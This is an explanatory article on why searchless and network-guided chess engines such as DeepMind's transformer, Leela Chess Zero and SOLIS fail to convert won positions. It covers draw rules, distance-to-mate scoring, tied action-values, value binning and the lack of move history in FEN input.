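# Why search-free and network-guided chess engines fail to finish won games

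## What must an engine do to win a won position, and what do these engines compute?

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. The strongest engines play far better than any human, and since 2017 several of them have relied on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from very large numbers of examples. Unexpectedly, some of these network-guided engines reach a winning position and then move a piece back and forth, repeat positions, and sometimes let the game end in a draw.

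Understanding how that can happen requires distinguishing between having a win and carrying it out, which players usually treat as the same thing.

### Staying ahead without winning

A player wins at chess by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. In a *won position*, one side can force checkmate whatever the opponent does. That side can make a move that keeps the position won without bringing checkmate any closer.

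The ending with king and rook against a lone king shows this. *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem using Logistic Regression, Decision Trees* (2021) uses a data set of such positions, in which White's fastest win takes at most sixteen moves. In one example, White has the king on c1 and the rook on c3, Black has the king on a2, and it is Black's turn. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) Black's only legal move is to a1, after which the rook gives mate on a3. If the rook goes to c4 instead, Black's only legal move is back to a2, and the rook can then return to c3, which restores the starting position. White can repeat these moves for as long as the rules permit without ever giving mate, even though a forced mate is available at every point.

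*Shuffling* means making moves like these, which keep a won position won but bring mate no closer. Users of the engine Leela Chess Zero also call it trolling.

Other careless moves throw away the win. With Black's king on a1, moving the rook to c2 leaves Black with no legal move and not in check, which is stalemate and a draw. Moving the rook to c4 keeps the win, so a test that looks only for worsened results will not catch it. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran a test of this kind on Leela Chess Zero. They compared its moves with a *tablebase*, a database that holds the exact result of every position with few pieces, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. On 24,692 positions with king and rook against king, the stronger of their two networks made no mistakes, even without search. An engine that repeated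 the loop above forever would also get a perfect score. Haque and colleagues recognised this gap and left for future work how often the program keeps the win while moving further from mate.

### The draw rules and the two distances

Two rules stop a player from shuffling indefinitely. *Article 9* of the laws of chess, published by the international chess federation (FIDE), allows a player to claim a draw by *threefold repetition* when the same position has just appeared, or is about to appear, for at least the third time. The appearances need not be consecutive. Two positions count as the same only if the same player has the move, the same kinds of piece stand on the same squares, and all the pieces have the same possible moves, so losing a right to castle makes a new position. The *fifty-move rule* allows a claim once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.

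Under both rules, the player whose turn it is must claim the draw. If nobody does, play continues until the same position has appeared five times, or until each side has made seventy-five moves without a capture or a pawn move. The game is then automatically a draw, unless the last of those seventy-five moves gives checkmate. Programmers can remove the need for a claim. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for which the third repetition and the fiftieth move without a capture or a pawn move were automatic draws.

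In the rook's loop, the starting position returns after two moves by each side, so Black can claim a draw once White has completed the loop twice. If White varied the rook's squares, the same position might never occur three times, and the fifty-move rule would apply instead. Since the win takes at most sixteen moves, White can waste more than thirty moves and still mate in time.

Harder endings leave less room for wasted moves. *Chess endgame statistics* recounts a 1978 experiment in which the grandmaster Walter Browne had king and queen against king and rook, a forced win, with the computer BELLE defending. Browne gave up after 45 moves because he was going to reach the fifty-move limit before he could win. He was trying to make progress and could not find how, whereas a shuffling engine may have the mating move among its candidates but rank it no higher than the rest.

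Engine programmers measure progress in plies. A *ply* is one move by one player, or half a full move. The *distance to mate*, which Haque and colleagues call depth to mate, is the number of plies to checkmate when the winner plays fastest and the loser resists longest. With the rook on c3 and Black to move from a2, the distance is two, because the king steps to a1 and White then mates. After the king's step, the distance is one. If White makes the shuffling move to c4 instead of mating, it rises to four, and two more plies return it to two. White can keep the win just by avoiding moves after which no forced mate exists, but has to reduce the distance to zero to finish the game.

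*Distance to zeroing* is the number of plies to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win, or to mate if mate comes first. Such a capture or pawn move resets the fifty-move count to zero. When Black has only a king and White has no pawns, White can't make either kind of move, so distance to zeroing equals distance to mate. In other positions, minimizing each distance can require a different move. For example, if White's queen can take a rook and keep the win, the distance to zeroing is one ply, but White may be able to mate a move sooner by leaving the rook alone.

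Lichess' *Op1*, which announces new tablebases, compares the common ways of measuring progress and concludes that only distance to zeroing reliably avoids a draw under the fifty-move rule where a player can avoid it. Some positions that are won in theory can't be won under that rule, however well one plays, because the defender can claim a draw. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* describes a seven-piece position in which Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) mentions another seven-piece position in which mate takes 545 full moves.

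The Syzygy tablebases, which are free to download, store results and distances in separate files. One set of tables records only whether each position is won, drawn or lost. A second set records the distance to zeroing, and revoof describes it as optional but necessary for reliably converting complicated endings. An engine with only the first set could find that the rook's moves to a3 and c4 both keep the win, but it couldn't use the tables to choose between them.

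### What the engines compute

Complete tablebases stop at seven pieces, so for most of a game an engine has no exact distance to use. It relies instead on a *value*, an estimate of how well the game will turn out from a given position. An *action-value* estimates how well the game will turn out after a given move in that position. A *policy* is any rule for choosing moves, such as playing the move with the highest action-value.

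Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins engine championships, gets its values mainly by search. Its underlying method, described in the Stockfish FAQ, is minimax. The program tries each of its moves and each reply, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. Then it repeats this one ply deeper. *Alpha-beta* search reaches the same answer with less work by skipping lines that provably cannot affect it. Stockfish also skips many lines that merely look poor. According to the FAQ, one version considered an average of about 1.5 moves per ply at depth 50, and this pruning makes Stockfish miss some short mates that a plain minimax search would find earlier.

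A small neural network scores the position at the end of each line. Stockfish adopted this network in August 2020 (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE evaluation*). It runs in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor, so the engine can search many positions.

The resulting score is in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit once measured material, but Stockfish now scales it so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. When the search finds a forced mate, as it often does near the end of a game, Stockfish instead reports the number of moves to mate.

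AlphaZero relies more on its network and searches far fewer positions. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, called the policy, and a value *v* between −1 and +1. It learned from 44 million chess games that AlphaZero played against itself. Each game received a score *z* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and training reduced the squared error (*z* − *v*)², so *v* came to estimate the expected result. The score did not depend on how many moves a win took.

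AlphaZero chooses its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which uses the network's probabilities and values to guide the growth of a tree of positions. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explains that the program plays the move the search visited most. MCTS averages the values in each part of the tree, whereas minimax uses the score of the best line. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaZero's search at 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for the 2017 version of Stockfish. In the match between the two programs, Stockfish resigned whenever its score stayed at −900 centipawns for ten consecutive moves, so AlphaZero could win games without delivering mate.

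Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project began with Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish. Volunteers run Leela's training games on their computers. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship by 53½–46½ in 2019 and 52½–47½ in 2020, so any trouble it had with simple endings did not come from general weakness at chess.

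A *searchless engine* scores the current moves with a network, without examining longer lines of play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built one from a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in positions from ten million human games, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move, and trained the transformer to predict the roughly 15.3 billion scores that resulted. Training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system is called *distillation*. The engine runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest action-value. The network's input is a FEN, a one-line description of the position that leaves out earlier positions.

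Before training, Ruoss and colleagues turned Stockfish's centipawns into a *win percentage* with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of 100 centipawns converts to about 59%, and one of 1,000 to about 97.5%. The name is a little misleading, because the number behaves more like an expected score, with a draw worth half a point, than like a probability of winning. A level position gets 50%, although Stockfish nearly always draws against itself from there.

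Engines that search also use distillation. Stockfish's first networks learned from the evaluations of moderate-depth searches, and the Stockfish project reported in 2026 that a strong Leela network had rescored all the training positions for version 19. Stockfish then searches using its network's estimates, whereas DeepMind's transformer picks moves directly from its own. AlphaZero's or Leela's network can also play without search, directly from its policy or its values, as Ruoss and colleagues did for comparison.

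DeepMind's 2024 transformer, which plays without search, has failed to finish won games. So has Leela Chess Zero, which uses search, both before and after its developers added a *moves-left head* in 2020. This network output predicts how many plies remain in the game.

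## Why does maximising the chance of winning give no reason to hurry?

Neither AlphaZero's training score nor a win percentage depends on how long a win takes. Ranking moves by either number favours moves that keep a win over moves that throw it away, but it doesn't favour moves that finish the game. This would be true even if the numbers were perfectly accurate.

Suppose White scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as in AlphaZero, with no penalty for delay. Define the value of a position as the result White gets if both sides play perfectly. A position that is won for White then has a value of +1. Any move that keeps the win leads to another position worth +1, and immediate mate is also worth +1, the maximum. All the moves that keep the win are therefore equally good by this measure.

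### A cycle of winning moves

UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), a set of lecture notes on programming board games, includes an example with king and queen against a lone king. One such position has White's king on d6, White's queen on b7 and Black's king on e8, with White to move. White has 29 legal moves. Queen to f7 lets Black capture the queen and draw. The other 28 moves keep the win, but only queen to e7 gives mate at once.

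White can also play the king to e6. Black then has to move to d8 or f8, and White can mate on the next move in either case. If Black chooses d8, White can instead move the king back to d6, after which Black's only legal move is back to e8. The table's count of plies to mate includes White's own move.

| Kings (White, Black) | White's move | Value | Plies to mate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
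| d6, e8 | Queen to e7 | +1 | 1 | Mate |
| d6, e8 | King to e6 | +1 | 3 | Black can go to d8 |
| e6, d8 | Queen to d7 | +1 | 1 | Mate |
| e6, d8 | King to d6 | +1 | 3 | Black must return to e8 |

The two king moves lead into each other, like the rook's moves between c3 and c4, so a player who always picks a highest-valued move can alternate between them forever. The +1 is the result White could get from each position, but a player who keeps repeating these moves never gets it.

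Choosing at random among the tied moves would eventually get White out of the loop. In the starting position, the chance of finding the mate is 1 in 28. A mate that needs several exact moves in a row would take far longer to find.

The same difficulty arises in shortest-path problems, in which a traveller moves between points in a network, incurs a cost for each step and tries to reach a destination at the lowest total cost. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy *proper* if it is certain to reach the destination from every starting point, and *improper* otherwise. When each choice leads to one definite next point, an improper policy goes round a cycle indefinitely from at least one starting point. If every cycle has a positive cost, the total cost of circling grows without limit. A traveller who knows the exact lowest cost of reaching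 the destination from each point will then arrive by always taking a step that minimises the cost of that step plus the remaining cost.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis warn that their results fail for problems in which all the costs are zero until a final, rewarded step. Chess is like this if only the result counts. (Black's replies complicate the comparison, but once they are fixed, White faces an ordinary path problem.)

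Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, reduce the difficulty to a single point and a destination. The traveller can stay put at cost *a* or leave at cost *b*. Let *a* be 0 and *b* be −1, so that leaving earns a reward of 1. The lowest possible total cost is −1, and only a traveller who leaves at some stage achieves it. Now compare the two choices in the usual way, by adding the cost of the step to the lowest possible cost from there on:

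leave: −1

stay: 0 + (−1) = −1

Because the choices tie, a traveller can pass this test at every step yet stay put for ever and earn nothing. Bertsekas and Yu make the general point that an improper policy, one that may never reach the goal, can satisfy the condition for optimality and still be strictly worse than the best policy.

### When the values are only estimates

Engines choose moves by estimated value, and estimates rarely tie exactly. A small error doesn't matter when one move wins and another loses the queen, but when two moves have the same true value, the choice depends entirely on the errors. Suppose queen to e7 and king to e6 are equally certain to win, but a network values them at 0.996 and 0.998. The engine plays the king move because of estimation error alone.

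The engine will play the king move again the next time it reaches this position, because a network without randomness gives the same output for the same input. If the network's errors happen to favour both king moves in the table, the engine repeats them on every circuit. Adding fresh random noise each turn would at least break the loop.

Estimates learned from real games do slightly favour faster wins, because real players make mistakes. A player with a 0.2% chance of throwing the win away on each move converts a mate in 3 about 99.4% of the time and a mate in 5 about 99.0% of the time. A network that learned these percentages would rank the shorter mate higher if its errors were well below 0.4 percentage points. For a stronger player, with a 0.01% chance of a mistake per move, the gap is only 0.02 points. So the better the play a network learns from, the harder it is to tell a shorter win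 from a longer one by the results.

The risk from delay, on the other hand, adds up. At 0.2% per move, the chance of throwing the win away at some point in *n* extra moves is 1 − 0.998ⁿ:

- 10 extra moves: about 2%
- 100 extra moves: about 18%

Ruoss and colleagues give this build-up of small risks as a reason why their engine might draw or even lose from an overwhelming position. The 0.2% is only an illustration, and the risk in a real game will vary. Each new position the engine wanders into is another chance to blunder. If it repeats a fixed loop, it meets no new positions, and the danger comes from the draw rules instead.

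SOLIS, an experimental chess engine that Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, is a clear case of wandering. Its network turns each position into a point in an abstract space, with positions won for White towards one end and positions won for Black towards the other. The engine searches a few plies ahead and picks the move that takes it furthest towards its own side's end. Hamara and colleagues trained the network on 5 million positions from DeepMind's data set, in which a mate in 1 and a mate in 20 both have a win probability of 1.0.

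In one game SOLIS played White against Stockfish, with both engines searching three plies deep. By White's fiftieth move, Black had only a king and pawns, while SOLIS had a rook, a knight and a pawn one step from becoming a queen. SOLIS could have promoted the pawn on any of the next 38 moves but never did. It gave away the knight, moved its king and rook back and forth, and drew on move 87. Hamara and colleagues write that SOLIS had trouble planning where "every trajectory is winning".

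The game shows that a short search doesn't solve the problem. Three plies are enough to find a pawn promotion, but a search only compares the scores at the ends of its lines, and these scores did not distinguish a quick win from a slow one. This is a single game, though, and Hamara and colleagues say only that such unnecessary draws and losses happen occasionally. SOLIS also has no record of earlier positions, so tied values may not fully explain the draw.

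### Making a shorter win worth more

One way to break the ties is to *discount* the reward, shrinking it a little for every ply of delay. With a discount of 0.99 per ply, a win that takes *n* plies is worth 0.99ⁿ. The winner makes both the first and the last move, so a mate in *k* full moves takes 2*k* − 1 plies.

- Mate in 3 (5 plies): 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951
- Mate in 5 (9 plies): 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914

In the queen example, mating at once is worth 0.99 and the king move is worth about 0.970. A player with exact discounted values now gets closer to mate with every move and can't go in circles. A loss in *n* plies is worth −0.99ⁿ, so the losing side has a reason to hold out as long as possible.

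Because discounting applies to uncertain wins as well as certain ones, it can make a player prefer a quick gamble to a slow but certain win. For example, a player might have to choose between a certain mate in 40 moves and a gamble that gives mate in 3 half the time and a draw otherwise. The certain mate takes 79 plies and is worth about 0.452. The gamble is worth about 0.475, so the discounted player takes it and gives up half of its wins to save time.

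A gentler discount of 0.9999 per ply fixes this, since the certain mate is then worth about 0.992 and the gamble about 0.500. But mate in 3 and mate in 5 then differ by only 0.0004, and a network's errors can easily be larger than that.

Bertsekas and Yu add a fixed charge instead. In their one-point problem, let every step cost an extra amount δ, however small. Leaving at once then costs −1 + δ, while staying for one step and then leaving costs −1 + 2δ. The tie has gone. They prove that with any such charge every optimal policy reaches the destination, provided that some policy can reach it and the lowest cost in the original problem is finite. (There is also a technical condition, which always holds when the choices are finite in number.)

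Conventional chess engines have long used a penalty of this kind. According to UC Irvine's notes, an alpha-beta search can easily fall into the king's loop if it gives every win the same score. The fix is to score a win as a large constant, WIN, minus the number of plies from the current position to mate. If WIN is 1,000, queen to e7 scores 999 and king to e6 scores 997. Chess Programming Wiki's *Checkmate* describes the same convention from the loser's side and reports that most programs of this type use it.

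Stockfish's source code sets the constant at 32,000. A mate in 3 scores 31,995, a mate in 5 scores 31,991, and the side facing mate gets the same numbers with a minus sign. The code allows for mates up to 246 plies away, so every mate score is at least 31,754. Wins found only through a tablebase score from 31,507 to 31,753, and the code does not treat any lower score as a certain win.

Stockfish doesn't have to choose between a sure win and a quick one, because the penalty for delay applies only to wins that its search has found. It still ranks a distant mate above any position that only looks good.

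Stockfish also ranks tablebase wins by distance. Since version 16, it has displayed a score of 200 pawns for a position that the tablebase lists as won, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each ply needed to reach it. A score of 199.50 means that Stockfish has found a forced way to reach such a position in 50 plies. The count stops at the tablebase position, so mate may be much further off.

Programmers have to be careful about where they count plies from when they store mate scores. An engine often reaches the same position by different move orders, so it stores scores in a table to avoid repeating work. Suppose it finds a position four plies into the search from which mate takes three more plies. With WIN at 1,000, the mate is seven plies from the start of the search and scores 993. If the engine later reaches the same position after only two plies, the correct score is 995, and reusing 993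 would make the mate look two plies further away than it is. UC Irvine's notes therefore recommend storing 997, the score counted from the position itself, and subtracting the number of plies the current search took to reach it.

None of this helps before the search finds a mate. A full search needs 9 plies to find a mate in 5, and would need 31 for the longest wins with king and rook against king, which take 16 moves. Until the search finds a mate, the engine has to rely on its ordinary evaluation to make progress.

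### When a slow win is good enough

A win in 120 moves earns the same point as a win in 20, and in some games an engine has no need to hurry. In Othello, each move adds a piece to the board, so a game can't last more than 64 moves or return to an earlier position. A player who keeps a winning position until the board is full has won. An Othello program can therefore score every win the same, according to UC Irvine's notes.

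In a version of chess without draw rules, a player who never made mistakes could also take as long as it liked and still have a won position. To finish the game, it would need a way of choosing between equally winning moves that did not leave it repeating positions for ever.

The objection holds even under the real draw rules, for a player whose exact values take account of the earlier positions and the fifty-move count. Suppose such a player has gone round the king's loop and is about to allow the starting position to occur for the third time. The king move back to d6 now lets Black claim a draw, so it is worth 0, while the mating move is still worth +1, and the player chooses mate. If the draws are automatic, as they were for AlphaZero, no game can go on for ever, and a player who keeps the value at +1 until the end must give mate.

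Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their estimates contain errors, so delay is risky. A network that takes only the current board as input also has to give the king's move to d6 the same value on the second circuit as on the first, even though the move was harmless before and now throws away the win.

Still, an engine needs to make progress, even if it doesn't need to find the fastest mate. Once an engine has found a mate, it can use mate scores to skip any line too long to contain a faster one. Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate Distance Pruning* reports that this shortcut adds little to playing strength because it applies only when the game is already decided.

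For a player who makes mistakes, the shortest win may not be the safest. A complicated mate in 8 with a 1% chance of a mistake on each move fails about 7.7% of the time, while a simple ending that takes 20 moves at 0.1% each fails about 2% of the time. Distance to mate is useful for choosing between moves that are about equally safe, but an engine that put it ahead of safety would lose some wins by hurrying.

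## Why does DeepMind's searchless transformer dither when every move wins?

DeepMind's transformer learned to value moves from Stockfish, whose mate scores favour a mate in 3 over a mate in 5. Ruoss and colleagues removed the distance to mate from the data before they trained the network, so the data no longer contained this preference.

### From Stockfish's scores to training labels

Ruoss and colleagues drew the training data from ten million games played on Lichess in February 2023. After they removed duplicates, about 530 million positions remained, with an average of about 29 legal moves each. Stockfish's 50-millisecond searches ran at full strength with no depth limit. Running them one at a time would have taken roughly 8,680 days, or almost 24 years. The team shuffled the resulting data set, called ChessBench, before training, so the positions of a game no longer followed one another.

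Ruoss and colleagues used the Lichess formula to convert Stockfish's centipawn scores into win percentages. These were the *labels* that the network learned to predict. When Stockfish found a forced mate, it returned the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the researchers replaced that number with a win percentage of 100%. A move that mates in 3 therefore got the same label as a move that mates in 5.

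Ruoss and colleagues then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal intervals, or *value bins*, and trained the network to predict which bin a move's win percentage fell into. Each bin is 100/128 = 0.78125 percentage points wide, so the top bin starts at 99.21875%. The formula gives the score at which a move enters it:

99.21875 = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

exp(0.00368208 × centipawns) = 99.21875 / 0.78125 = 127

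centipawns = ln(127) / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316

Any advantage of more than about 13 pawns therefore lands in the same bin as a forced mate.

| Stockfish's output for a move | Win percentage | Bin (out of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| +100 centipawns | 59.1% | 76 |
| +1,000 centipawns | 97.5% | 125 |
| +1,316 centipawns | 99.2% | 128 |
| +2,000 centipawns | 99.9% | 128 |
| Mate in 5 | 100% | 128 |
| Mate in 3 | 100% | 128 |

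The crowding in the top bin is a separate problem from the mate labels. Until an engine finds a mate, a rising centipawn score can lead it towards one, for example by favouring a pawn promotion. Suppose White is 15 pawns ahead and can go 24 pawns ahead by promoting. Stockfish scores the promotion clearly higher, but a quiet move that keeps the 15-pawn lead falls into the same bin. SOLIS, the engine that left a pawn one step from promotion for 38 moves, learned from positions with these same win percentages.

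Even if Stockfish's internal mate scores (31,995 for a mate in 3, 31,991 for a mate in 5) had been kept, putting them through the formula would have erased the distance to mate. Treated as centipawns, both scores come within 10⁻⁴⁸ of a percentage point of 100%, and ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, would store both as exactly 100%. The same would happen to the scores of about 200 pawns that Stockfish gives to tablebase wins.

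The flattening makes sense for a formula that estimates results, since a player who is 20 pawns ahead wins about as often as one who is 30 pawns ahead. It becomes a problem when an engine has to choose between two such positions using only the formula's estimates.

### Why the engine still has a favourite move

The network takes a FEN and one candidate move and outputs a probability for each of 128 win-percentage bins. The engine multiplies each bin's win percentage by its probability and sums the results to get the move's expected action-value, which it compares across moves to choose one.

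The first version of the paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (February 2024), used a standard training penalty called the *log loss*, which is −log *p* when the network gives probability *p* to the correct bin. For a move with a mate label, the correct bin is always the top one, and the penalty is zero only when that bin gets all the probability. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every such move the same value, about 99.61% if each bin is represented by its midpoint.

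Real networks get close to this without reaching it. Suppose the network's probabilities for two mating moves are:

- Mate in 5: 97% for the top bin and 3% for the bin below, an action-value of 99.586%
- Mate in 3: 95% for the top bin and 5% for the bin below, an action-value of 99.570%

The engine plays the mate in 5 because of a difference of 0.016 percentage points.

The forum post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* says that the network "doesn't distinguish between moves that lead to mate" because it predicts only a bin. This is true of the labels but not quite of the outputs, so the engine still ranks one move highest in each position.

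A higher output means the network puts more probability on the top bin, perhaps because the position resembles many training positions with that label. It doesn't mean mate is closer. Training doesn't penalize the network for scoring the slower of two mates higher, as long as it puts both firmly in the top bin.

The network could still favour short mates slightly, for two reasons. It may recognise a mate in 1 more easily than a mate in 12, and would then put slightly more probability in the top bin. Stockfish, given only 50 milliseconds, can also miss a long mate and return a centipawn score, which gives the move a label just below 100%. But Stockfish will usually find both a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 in that time, and the two moves then get identical labels.

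The network's ranking of moves matched Stockfish's loosely even in ordinary positions. In the first version of the paper, the largest network chose Stockfish's top move in 69.4% of test positions. Its ranking of all the legal moves had an average correlation of only 0.30 with Stockfish's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ruoss and colleagues did not measure this separately for won positions, but the low correlation suggests that very small differences in the network's scores are a poor guide to which move is better.

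### Blurring the bins

The later version of the paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, uses a different penalty called *HL-Gauss*. It spreads the label over neighbouring bins with a bell curve centred on the exact win percentage, instead of giving the whole label to one bin. The penalty is therefore smaller when the network puts some probability on a bin next to the correct one than when it puts that probability on a distant bin.

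The standard deviation of the curve is three quarters of a bin's width. (The paper prints this as about 0.05, but 0.75/128 is about 0.006.) If the part of the curve above 100% is cut off and the rest scaled up to compensate, the targets for two kinds of winning move are:

| Label | Top bin | Second bin | Third bin | Expected action-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any forced mate (100%) | 82% | 17% | 1% | 99.46% |
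| +1,600 centipawns (99.72%) | 71% | 26% | 2% | 99.37% |

HL-Gauss therefore keeps some of the information that plain bins lose. Two large centipawn scores in the top bin now have slightly different targets, and a forced mate ranks above both. But all forced mates still share one target, however wide or narrow the curve, because they are all labeled exactly 100%.

Labeling every mate 100% removes the information needed to choose between them, while the bins add to the problem mainly before Stockfish has found a mate. Ruoss and colleagues mention both causes together. The two versions of the paper give the same Lichess ratings, so the networks that played the online games were probably the earlier ones, trained without the blurring.

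### More bins, or a different target

Doubling the number of bins to 256 would raise the start of the top bin to 99.61%, or about 1,505 centipawns. The network could then separate a lead of 14 pawns from one of 16. It still couldn't separate one mate from another, however many bins it had, because all mates are assigned the same win percentage. Predicting that percentage directly, without bins, wouldn't solve this.

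Ruoss and colleagues tested a small network with between 16 and 256 bins. With 128 bins, it solved 83.8% of chess puzzles and chose Stockfish's top move in 63.4% of test positions. With 256 bins, the figures were 83.7% and 63.0%. The finer bins brought no general benefit, but neither test measures how well a network finishes won games.

DeepMind also trained networks to predict the value of a position rather than a move. An engine can use such a network by trying each legal move and choosing the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. But if every position in which the opponent faces a forced mate has the same value, the engine still can't distinguish between the moves that force mate.

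*Behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the expert's move directly, looks more promising. Stockfish prefers faster mates, so a network that copied its moves might learn to finish games without an explicit measure of the distance to mate.

The transformer dithers because Ruoss and colleagues defined the move to copy as the legal move with the highest win percentage, after converting every mate to 100%. If three moves lead to mate, all three tie and the tie-break is arbitrary, so the label may be the slowest of the three. If the tie-break followed a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, the network could learn that rule, which would make its play more consistent without bringing mate any closer.

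Cloning could still help in some won positions. If only one move leads to a mate that Stockfish finds in 50 milliseconds, that move is the label, and the network has a clear example to copy. Simple endings often have several such moves, and the label isn't reliably the one that mates fastest.

Cloning also produced weaker play overall: when all three kinds of network trained on the same 40 million examples, the cloning network finished about 250 rating points behind the other two in a tournament between them. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this mainly to the information lost by recording only the best move, and suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. That might well improve ordinary play, but a distribution calculated from the win percentages would weight every mating move equally.

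### A choice between two knight checks

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game between their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters, and a human with a Lichess blitz rating of 2145. The network, playing White, could have forced mate in 3 with a knight check on h6. It instead gave check with a knight on d6, which forced mate in 5 and belongs in the same top bin as the faster mate.

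Mate in 5 is still a win, so this one move did no harm. But after Black's reply White needs to find another move that brings mate closer, and several moves may again look equally good. The engine has no record of the five-move mate it was in the middle of, so it may start a different mate, then another, and finish none of them. Ruoss and colleagues explain that an engine with neither search nor memory cannot guarantee that it will continue its plan.

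A player with exact distances to mate could finish every won game without memory, by looking only at the current board, though it would seem to be following a plan. An engine without those distances could use memory to avoid undoing its last move, or a deep enough search to find the mate again on every turn. The transformer has neither memory nor search, so it can't make up for the missing distances.

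The resulting play, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as "somewhat random", may involve little actual randomness. According to the first version of the paper, the engine chose moves by chance only during the first five full moves of a game, to add variety. After that it always played the move with the highest action-value, so the same input would produce the same move.

A FEN includes the move number and the fifty-move count, so the network receives slightly different text even when the pieces return to an earlier position. If the estimated win probabilities of two moves differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, that change in the text could reverse their order and lead the network to choose a different move this time.

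### Letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves

For online games, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to help the engine choose among winning moves. Before each move, they checked whether the network's five highest-rated moves all had predicted win percentages above 99%. If so, Stockfish evaluated those five moves too. If it also put them all above 99%, the engine played the one Stockfish ranked first.

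This gives the engine a consistent way to choose between winning moves. Stockfish can find the mates by search and compare their lengths, which the win percentages don't show. It has to rank the five moves by its own scores, because two mates would tie at 100% again if it used the converted win percentages.

The 99% threshold corresponds to about 1,248 centipawns, a little below the start of the top bin. A move passes only if the network is very confident that it wins. For example, if the network puts more than about 1.2% of the move's probability on a level position, worth 50%, and the rest in the top bin, the expected action-value drops below 99%.

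The rule also applies only when at least five moves win. If four moves keep the win and the fifth-best draws, the network has to choose on its own. It could fail to distinguish between four winning moves just as it does between five, and two are enough to form a loop.

Even when the rule applies, the fastest mate may not be among the five candidates. In the earlier example with king and queen against king, 28 moves kept the win and only one gave mate at once. If the network's top five were chosen at random from those 28, they would include the mating move only about 18% of the time. Otherwise, Stockfish would have to play the best of the five, which might be a mate in 2. That is usually good enough, because Stockfish chooses again on the next turn, but all five moves might fail to bring mate closer.

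The forum post describes the remedy as "letting Stockfish finish the game". Stockfish actually chooses only from the network's shortlist, and the test is repeated on every move, but in a simple ending with dozens of winning moves the result may be much the same. An engine that plays most of the game without search then relies on a searching engine to deliver mate, so games played with this help can't be used to measure how often the network would have failed alone.

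Google DeepMind's public code release, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), includes the trained networks and a notebook for calculating the win percentage of every legal move in a position, so anyone can check how similarly a network rates the winning moves. The README explains how to run puzzles and tournaments but doesn't mention the Stockfish rule, so anyone counting draws from won positions would first need to check whether the rule is active.

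## Why can a network that sees only the current board walk into a repetition?

DeepMind's transformer was trained on data that scored every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the data didn't show how many moves away the mate was. The network also receives no record of earlier positions, so it can't tell when a move would produce the same position for the third time and let the opponent claim a draw. Better training wouldn't fix this, because the input lacks the necessary information.

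### What a FEN leaves out

A FEN has six fields. With White's king on c1 and rook on c4, Black's king on a2 and White to move, it might read:

`8/8/8/8/2R5/8/k7/2K5 w - - 17 71`

| Field | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 8/8/8/8/2R5/8/k7/2K5 | The board row by row from the top; digits count empty squares and capitals are White's pieces |
| Side to move | w | White |
| Castling rights | - | Neither side can castle |
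| En passant square | - | No pawn has just advanced two squares |
| Half-move clock | 17 | Plies since the last capture or pawn move |
| Move number | 71 | Full moves, counting the current one |

No field shows which positions have occurred before. Both games below start with the rook on c3, Black's king on a2 and Black to move, a position that has not come up earlier in either game. In each game, White twice misses a mate in one, as a shuffling engine might.

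| Ply | Repeating game | Varied game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Black) | King to a1 | King to a1 |
| 2 (White) | Rook to c4 | Rook to c5 |
| 3 (Black) | King to a2 | King to a2 |
| 4 (White) | Rook to c3 | Rook to c6 |
| 5 (Black) | King to a1 | King to a1 |
| 6 (White) | Rook to c4 | Rook to c4 |
| 7 (Black) | King to a2 | King to a2 |

If both games began with the half-move clock at 10, they now have the FEN above. White's fastest win is rook to c3, which forces Black's king to a1 and allows mate on the next move. This works in the varied game, but in the repeating game rook to c3 repeats the starting position for the third time, so Black can claim a draw.

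The move is therefore worth 100% in the varied game and 50% in the repeating one, but a network that takes only the FEN has to give it the same number in both. Any number is at least 25 percentage points off in one of the games. The training labels have the same limitation, because Ruoss and colleagues discarded duplicate boards before Stockfish scored them, so each board has one set of labels however many games it came from. They acknowledge that their input is *non-Markovian*, meaning that it omits history that affects what can happen next.

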